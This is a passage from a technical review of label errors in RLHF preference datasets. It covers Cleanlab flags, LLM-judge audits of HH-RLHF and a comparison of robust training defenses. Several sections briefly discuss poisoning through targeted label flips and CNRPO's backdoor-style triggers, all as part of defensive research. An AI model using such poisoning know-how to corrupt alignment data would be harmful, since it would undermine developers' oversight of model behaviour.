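The reward model was more likely to contradict the annotator when the rejected response was eloquent or harmless, or when the chosen one was sexually explicit or violated someone's privacy. Some annotators probably made mistakes on such pairs. But the reward model had only 435 million parameters, and it may have relied on these obvious features where the annotator noticed something else. Revel and colleagues conclude that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators', but the two models could share a mistaken interpretation.

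### Automatic flags

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates noise with Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. The results vary enormously:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
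| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

In its basic form, the method behind Cleanlab has three steps:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and use it to predict the probability of each label. An example's own label then can't influence its prediction.
2. For each label, take all the examples that carry it and average the probability that the classifier gives to that label. This average becomes the label's threshold.
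3. Flag an example if the classifier gives a different label a probability at or above that label's threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives responses labeled "good" an average 80% probability of being good. If it gives a response labeled "bad" an 85% probability of being good, Cleanlab flags that response. The label may be wrong, but the annotator may instead have unusual taste or have noticed a subtle error that the classifier missed.

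A weak classifier causes a bigger problem, because it can lead Cleanlab to flag nearly half of a dataset even if every label is correct. If the classifier can't tell the labels apart, its predictions and the thresholds will all be close to 50%, so about half of the examples will exceed the threshold for the opposite label.

This may explain the two highest figures. HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs, so the 321,600 samples appear to be single responses, each labeled as chosen or rejected. A good response can still lose to a better one, so a classifier given only one response lacks the information to predict its label reliably. The 39% therefore probably reflects missing information as well as wrong labels.

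SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, infers preferences from Reddit votes instead of asking annotators to compare responses. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one under the same post, the dataset treats the later comment as preferred. Voters may have rewarded a joke or an opinion they shared, and they weren't necessarily comparing the two comments. In the figures that Gao, Alon and Metzler collect, a reward model contradicts about 26% of SHP's labels, a much smaller share than Cleanlab flags.

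Low figures don't prove the labels are good either. HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of single responses, so the classifier's input includes what the annotator rated, and the labels are easier to predict. If all annotators overrate confident answers, a classifier can learn to predict those inflated ratings, and Cleanlab will have no basis for flagging them.

### Checking labels against similar pairs

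In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched HH-RLHF for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each pair, they found the 15 other pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed a language model these examples one at a time, with their human labels, and measured how much each changed the probability the model gave to the original pair's label. They flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme results, about 5% of the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

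Gemini judged 32.4% of the flagged labels suspicious, more than twice the 14.9% rate for labels chosen at random, but it accepted the other two thirds. In HelpSteer2, where the flagged cases were similar responses with opposite ratings, Gemini confirmed 18 of 70 contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 in a random comparison group. The confirmed cases included invented citations and wrong dates in responses that annotators had given the top score.

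The random samples are more useful than the flags for estimating the error rate of a whole dataset. The estimates from these samples are 14.9% for the training data of HH-RLHF and 18.4% for its test data, but they depend heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 review the test pairs again, all three judges gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors in the test data, while at least two judges confirmed 118 and all three confirmed 38. If requiring all three judges to agree reduced the errors in the random test sample by the same proportion, the estimated error rate would fall from 18.4% to under 4%.

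Song and colleagues think the judges differ mainly in how readily they call a label wrong. No humans checked the verdicts, and the researchers acknowledge that language models may agree with each other because they have the same leanings.

Estimates for HH-RLHF alone thus range from 15% to 39%:

| Audit | What the auditors compared the labels with | Share of labels in doubt |
|---|---|---:|
| Song and colleagues | Gemini's verdict on randomly chosen pairs | 15% of training pairs, 18% of test pairs |
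| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on the same data | About 25% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Eight public reward models | 26% |
| Revel and colleagues | One small reward model trained on the same data | 26% |
| Song and colleagues | Three language models asked which response is better | About 37% of test pairs |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | A classifier's predictions for single responses | 39% of responses |

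Three of these audits estimate an error rate of about 25%, but their agreement doesn't confirm that rate. All three compared the same labels with reward models, which tend to follow the majority's preferences. We would expect them to find a similar share of mismatches whether the cause was labeling errors or differences in taste.

### Which records each test needs

An auditor who wants to know why labels are in doubt needs more than the prompt and the two responses:

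- Repeated items, with a code for each annotator, show how often people contradict themselves.
- The display order shows whether annotators favor a position on the screen.
- Annotator codes, with several people judging each pair, help to separate lasting differences in taste from random slips.
- Timestamps show whether choices change during a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would add workload, breaks and earlier material, since a timestamp alone can't show what tired someone.
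- Provenance records show who supplied each label and whether anybody changed it later, which an auditor needs in order to investigate poisoning.

For shared bias, none of these records is enough, and the auditor needs the outside evidence described earlier.

The table rates the evidence for five explanations in each of six data sources. "Shown" means a direct check found cases but may not have measured how many there are. "Suggested" means the evidence fits the explanation but also fits others. "Untested" means the records might allow a test, but the studies covered so far didn't include one.

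| Dataset | Individual mistakes | Shared bias | Inconsistent answers | Fatigue | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Suggested | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable | Suggested |
| HH-RLHF | Shown | Suggested | Not testable | Not testable | Suggested |
| HelpSteer2 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Not testable | Suggested |
| PRISM | Suggested | Untested | Shown | Untested | Suggested |
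| Arena votes | Suggested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Not testable |
| SHP | Suggested | Untested | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |

People who judged some HH-RLHF pairs again found individual mistakes and explained why the labels were wrong. The conflicting scores in PRISM described earlier show inconsistent answers, because some were for identical prompts and responses. The slight preference for the second response in HelpSteer2 only suggests inconsistency, because the order may not have caused it. Arena's users judge answers to their own prompts, so a second person rarely votes on the same pair.

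Poisoning isn't in the table because outsiders can't test for it in any of these datasets.

The table also does not reliably show which failures are most common. Fatigue has no "shown" or "suggested" entries because the public data rarely include the records needed to look for it.

### What choices alone can't settle

Better records would answer many of these questions, but there is a limit to what any record of choices can show. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the result of what a person wants, written as a reward function $R$, and how they turn wants into choices, which they call a planner $p$. An observer sees only the resulting choices:

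$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any reward function, some planner would lead to exactly the observed choices. A person who always picks response A might want A and choose well, want B and always choose the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and pick A out of habit. If we know nothing about the planner, the person's choices can't rule out any of these.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation of people's choices doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest possible one. One is that people choose perfectly and want exactly whatever they chose. Another, of nearly the same length, is that people want the opposite of what they chose and choose as badly as possible. A realistic account has to describe people's biases as well as their values, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be considerably more complex.

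Preference labels have the same ambiguity. Suppose 73% of annotators choose a reassuring medical answer over a frank one, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1. We can explain the labels in two ways:

| | Reassuring answer's true lead | Undeserved bonus for reassurance | Predicted share choosing it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotators have no bias | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Annotators are too easily reassured | −1 | 2 | 73% |

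The developer should train the model to reassure people more if the first explanation is right, and to be franker if the second is. Collecting a million more labels of the same kind wouldn't show which is right, because both explanations predict the same result. Annotator codes and timestamps wouldn't help either if the bias affects all annotators equally and doesn't change over time.

In practice, we can rule out many explanations with modest assumptions. One is that annotators don't consistently choose what they like least, which few people would dispute. Another, which also seems reasonable, is that people judge better when they have the relevant facts and enough time. A developer who accepts this can show some annotators the patient's test results and what happened after each kind of advice. If most of them switch to the frank answer, the second explanation becomes much more plausible.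 In the television-shopping study, simulated customers likewise saw the outcome before they judged the chatbot.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such assumptions, even if they work, have to come from somewhere other than the observed choices. This matters most when the new evidence doesn't change annotators' minds. Some will see the test results and still prefer the reassuring answer, and the developer then has to decide whether they are making a mistake or value comfort.

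## Which defense works against which kind of error

Researchers usually test a defense on the kind of error they designed it for, and it usually works on that kind. But developers often don't know which kinds of error a dataset contains, so it also matters how a defense performs on the others. Only a few experiments test this, either by trying one method on several kinds of error or several methods on the same labels.

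### One method, several kinds of error

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this sort. Its method, R3M, gives each label its own correction term and penalizes the total size of these terms, so most of them stay at zero. The penalty weight λ caps the size of each label's loss gradient with respect to the score gap. When λ is 0.3, a label that strongly contradicts the reward model contributes a gradient of size 0.3 instead of nearly 1.

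They trained three simulated robots on labels from three kinds of simulated annotator. A score of 1 means that a robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. The table shows scores with the usual loss and then with R3M, at the strongest setting of each error:

| Simulated annotator | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsure on close pairs | 0.79 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.65 |
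| Gives too much weight to the end of a clip | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Gets the clearest pairs wrong | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R3M helped in all nine cases, but training still failed when the annotator got the clearest pairs wrong, even though only 25% of those labels were wrong. The theory behind R3M assumes that wrong labels become rarer as the dataset grows, so it doesn't cover a constant error rate of 25%. By contrast, in Wu's experiment, described earlier, errors on clear pairs did little damage, while errors on close pairs did a lot. The two studies used different tasks and models, so we can't yet say which pairs are the worst to get wrong.

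Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model to predict how strongly annotators preferred a response, on the seven-point scale of HelpSteer2. They corrupted the labels in two ways, either replacing a label with a random one or shifting it one step up or down. Average scores on RewardBench were:

| Share of labels corrupted | Replaced at random | Shifted by one step |
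|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Random replacement reverses fewer preferences than the replacement rate suggests. Three of the seven levels favor the other response and one is a tie, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. A one-step shift never reverses a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. These shifts go up and down equally often, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them systematic, so the result doesn't show that the model is robust to a bias toward long answers.

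The model also scored slightly higher with every label shifted than with none, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, replacing 25% of the labels made almost no difference (0.655 against 0.654). The researchers corrupted the labels for only one training method, so we can't tell how much of this robustness comes from the seven-point scale.

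A third comparison uses the two kinds of noise that Im and Li defined, random flips and errors that depend on difficulty. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF at a 40% noise level. Their method, PORT, gives less weight to the parts of a pair where the model finds the rejected text much more probable than the chosen text. They compared it with SamS, which selects training examples, and Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model:

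| Method | Win rate, random flips | Win rate, difficulty-dependent errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain DPO | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| SamS | 60.1% | 57.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 65.9% | 62.5% |

The two kinds of error hurt plain DPO equally, but every defense helped less against the errors that depend on difficulty, probably because a wrong label on a close pair barely contradicts the model's prediction and so is hard to detect.

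Zhu and colleagues also work out when giving suspicious labels less weight is likely to help. Near the start of training, the model doesn't yet distinguish between the responses, so reducing the weights removes more signal than noise at any flip rate below one half. Reducing them starts to help once the model separates most of the correctly labeled pairs.

### Several methods on the same labels

Almost every defense helps against random flips. When Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the AlpacaFarm dataset, plain DPO had a win rate of 56.8%. Label smoothing reached 60.5%, robust DPO 62.1%, SamS 64.8% and PORT 67.6%.

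The picture changes when someone chooses the flips. In their paper on Trim-K, Yang and colleagues also tested defenses built for other problems. The table shows how far each trained model ended up from one trained by plain DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. In the last three columns, 30% of the labels are wrong:

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Flips on the most influential pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
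|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, built for changes in the population | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

A different method does best in each of the last three columns. Robust DPO is four times as good as plain DPO against random flips but almost four times as bad against the targeted attack. Its correction also amplifies the attacker's flips, here by a factor of 2.5. The model WDPO trains changes little under any of the errors, but it is far from the clean model even when the labels are clean.

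The zeros in the first column depend on the developer knowing that there was no attack. When Yang and colleagues left Trim-K configured for 48,000 flips when there were none, it removed 30% of the correct data and ended up at 0.018, compared with 0.007 for the softer version.

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) provides the best comparison of defenses against shared bias. It made 30% of a training set favor much longer responses. Models trained with plain DPO then wrote answers averaging 407 tokens, compared with 450 for robust DPO and 363 for CNRPO, the paper's own method. Robust DPO still had the highest win rate, at 57%, compared with 49% for CNRPO and 36% for plain DPO, but GPT-4 was the judge and may have favored longer answers.

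A second test reversed labels so that the data favored harmful answers. Robust DPO was slightly less harmful than plain DPO when 5% or 10% of the data was biased, but more harmful at 15%, where its harmfulness score was 3.96, compared with 3.67 for plain DPO and 2.94 for CNRPO.

### What a benchmark of data cleaning measures

These experiments all use artificial errors. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, instead applied 13 cleaning methods to four existing datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on the results with DPO, and had a separate reward model score its answers. Six of their results, including the one without cleaning, show the pattern:

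| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models contradict | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o contradicts | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip those labels instead | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
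| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing doubtful pairs worked better than flipping their labels in every case shown. Flipping helps only if the label is wrong, and some of the flagged labels were right. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as greetings and vague questions, where the model would learn little from either label.

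The method in the last row doesn't use the labels, yet it improved the score clearly on two datasets and very slightly on a third. A higher score after cleaning therefore doesn't show that a method found labeling errors. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known correct answers, they can't measure how many good labels each method removes. The evaluation may also be circular, because a reward model judged the data that other reward models had cleaned. A bias they all share, such as a preference for lists or length, would look like an improvement.

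Within those limits, the six-model vote is the strongest general cleaning method in the benchmark. Across eight training methods, removing the labels it flagged raised the average score in 30 of 32 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a large drop, from 6.92 to 4.31, for a method called CPO on HelpSteer2. Robust DPO scored lower than plain DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Its settings may be the cause, but we would also expect this result if the errors in real data aren't mostly random flips.

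Bukharin and colleagues got mixed results from a simpler filter. They trained a model with DPO, removed the pairs where its prediction contradicted the label or was uncertain, and trained again. The win rate rose from 57.7% to 62.6% for summaries but fell from 59.9% to 55.1% for dialogue.

### Defenses and errors compared

The next table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Experiment" means at least one experiment found a benefit, however small. "Theory" means only a proof or calculation supports the defense. "Harmful" means an experiment or calculation shows that the defense makes things worse in a typical case. Influence limits are methods like Trim-K that restrict how much influence any set of labels can have. Better elicitation means changing the question or what annotators can see.

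| Kind of error | More labels and voting | Loss correction | Filtering by model confidence | Annotator weighting | Feature debiasing | Influence limits | Better elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Theory | Experiment | Experiment | Untested | Untested | Experiment | Untested |
| Difficulty-dependent errors | Theory | Experiment | Experiment | Untested | Untested | Untested | Theory |
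| Shared bias | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Experiment | Untested | Experiment |
| Context-dependent inconsistency | Theory | Theory | Untested | Untested | Theory | Untested | Theory |
| Fatigue and low effort | Theory | Theory | Untested | Theory | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Poisoned labels | Theory | Harmful | Harmful | Untested | Untested | Experiment | Untested |
| Honest disagreement | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Untested | Theory |
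| No errors | Untested | Harmful | Harmful | Untested | Untested | Harmful | Untested |

Some favorable entries are weak. Trim-K's gain against random flips was tiny (0.039 versus 0.041). The "theory" entry for loss correction under inconsistency covers only errors that depend on the order of the responses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that randomly swapping the two responses turns such errors into ordinary symmetric flips.

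Filtering by confidence is harmful under shared bias because the model learns the bias too. In the earlier example, 62% of labels favor a response that is longer but worse. A model trained on these labels will predict that the longer response wins, so the filter will flag the 38% of labels that are correct. If the developer removes them, every remaining label is wrong. R3M has a milder version of the same problem. With λ at 0.3, it would increase the longer response's undeserved lead from 0.5 to about 1.5.

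As earlier sections showed, voting reinforces a bias that most annotators share and discards the sincere preferences of a minority. Loss correction, filtering and annotator weighting have similar effects, and feature debiasing can remove a sincere preference for lists.

When nobody attacks, Trim-K only discards good data. In tests on clean data, it did more damage than removing the same number of pairs at random.

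Other defenses also increase error when the labels are clean. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations with no flipped labels, in which an idealized method had an error of 0.162. Two methods that assume some labels are flipped had errors of 0.250 and 0.311, and one based on trimming had an error of 0.722.

### A case with 25% disagreement

Suppose two annotators label each of 50,000 pairs of responses and disagree on 25% of them. If all annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every pair, about 15% of the labels are wrong. The team could then drop the 12,500 disputed pairs, and only about 3% of the remaining pairs would have the wrong label. But if the disagreement comes from closely matched responses or different tastes, dropping those pairs would remove the evidence that people are divided.

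The first tests use existing records, so they require no new labels. If the team randomized the order of the responses, each position should win about half the time. With 100,000 labels, chance rarely moves that share by more than 0.3 percentage points, so a share of 51% would indicate a real bias toward one position. The team can also look for annotators who work faster than anyone can read or who disagree with their partners unusually often.

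Next, the team should ask annotators 1,000 of their old questions again and give them 500 new pairs with an obvious answer. At 50 cents a label, this costs $750. Together, the two results narrow down the cause:

| Same person changes their answer | Wrong on obvious pairs | Likely cause | What to do |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| About 25% | About 15% | Slips on all kinds of pairs | Find careless annotators, then correct for the remaining flips |
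| About 25% | Under 2% | Close pairs or no real preference | Keep the disputed pairs, and allow ties in future |
| About 5% | Under 2% | Lasting differences in taste or interpretation | Keep annotator codes and ask people for their reasons |
| About 5% | About 15% | Some people are consistently wrong | Interview them and collect their labels again with clearer instructions |

The second and fourth rows show why the team shouldn't start with a correction. If errors occur only on close pairs, as in the second row, correcting for a 15% flip rate would push the scores of clear winners up without limit. If 15% of the annotators misread the criterion the same way every time, as might happen in the fourth row, weighting annotators by consistency would give their labels more weight.

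None of these results rules out a shared bias, so the team also needs a third test. For another $300, it could ask three people to judge each of 200 pairs in which the responses differ only in length or tone. If the padded responses win clearly more than half the time, and the team doesn't want to reward padding, it should correct for length before using any filter or vote. It should also have experts check some factual answers against sources, since people may be missing errors that this test wouldn't reveal.

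The last test checks for poisoning. The team picks three subjects that someone might want to influence and has trusted people relabel 100 pairs on each, at a cost of $150. If the new labels on one subject show the opposite preference, the team should find out who supplied the old ones and replace them. It should consider Trim-K only if it suspects a large attack and can't find the source.

The four paid tests need 2,400 labels and cost $1,200, not counting the experts' time. The original labels would have cost $50,000 at the same rate.

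### Could one flexible method handle everything?

A critic might say that the team could skip the tests and use a method flexible enough for every kind of error. It isn't hard to write one down. For annotator $a$, the probability of a label for A could be

$$\varepsilon_a + (1-2\varepsilon_a)\,\sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b\,(f_A - f_B) + c\,o\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_a$ is the annotator's flip rate, $b$ is the undeserved bonus for a feature such as length, and $c$ is the bonus for appearing first. The order $o$ is 1 if A came first and −1 if B did.

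The values are hard to find. The team can estimate $c$ from display order if they randomized it. But they can't distinguish $b$ from a sincere taste for detail using the labels alone, and $\varepsilon_a$ is much easier to estimate with obvious pairs. The flexible method therefore needs the test results as inputs. Poisoned labels don't fit the formula, because an attacker can choose them in any pattern.

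CNRPO comes closest to such a method in practice. It first teaches the model to show each bias when the prompt contains a trigger, using the same technique as a backdoor attack. During the main training, it then steers the model away from the behavior the triggers produce. When Afzali and colleagues combined a length bias with a bias toward harmful answers, average response length fell from 380 tokens with plain DPO to 324 with CNRPO, and the harmfulness score fell from 2.60 to 2.21. But the method needs a separate dataset of examples for each bias, so it can't remove a bias that nobody has identified.

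A flexible method works better when it has to handle only a narrower family of errors. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* had an error of 0.178 in simulations without flips, close to the idealized 0.162. With flips, it did about as well as a likelihood designed for random flips (0.381 against 0.385). A developer who knows that most labels are right and the errors are scattered can reasonably use a method like this without knowing the exact error rate.

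### Would AI feedback remove the problem?

The other objection is that developers could have a language model label the pairs instead of people. This would remove some errors, because a model doesn't get tired, rush for the pay or click the wrong button. It can also check facts in minutes when a person would need an hour.

The benchmark by Yeh and Li tests relabeling directly. Flipping every label that GPT-4o contradicted made the trained model worse on all four datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose original labels also came from a language model. Part of the problem was that GPT-4o had to choose one response even when both were harmful, and its choice in those cases was close to random. People have the same problem with such pairs, so a better judge wouldn't fix it, but a "both bad" option might.

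That version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But if one model labels all 100,000 pairs, the remaining errors all come from the same judge, so they are shared more than errors from a group of human labelers. Asking the model again adds little, and several models together may provide only about as much information as two independent judges. Switching to AI labels therefore moves a developer from the rows for flips and fatigue in the table of defenses to the row for shared bias, where voting, filtering and loss correction all do harm.

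AI judges are more useful for finding doubtful labels than for replacing them. Removing the labels that GPT-4o contradicted improved three of the four datasets, and using the six-model vote instead improved all four. A developer could also have people review the flagged pairs and keep the correct labels that automatic removal would discard. People still have to decide what the labels should record.
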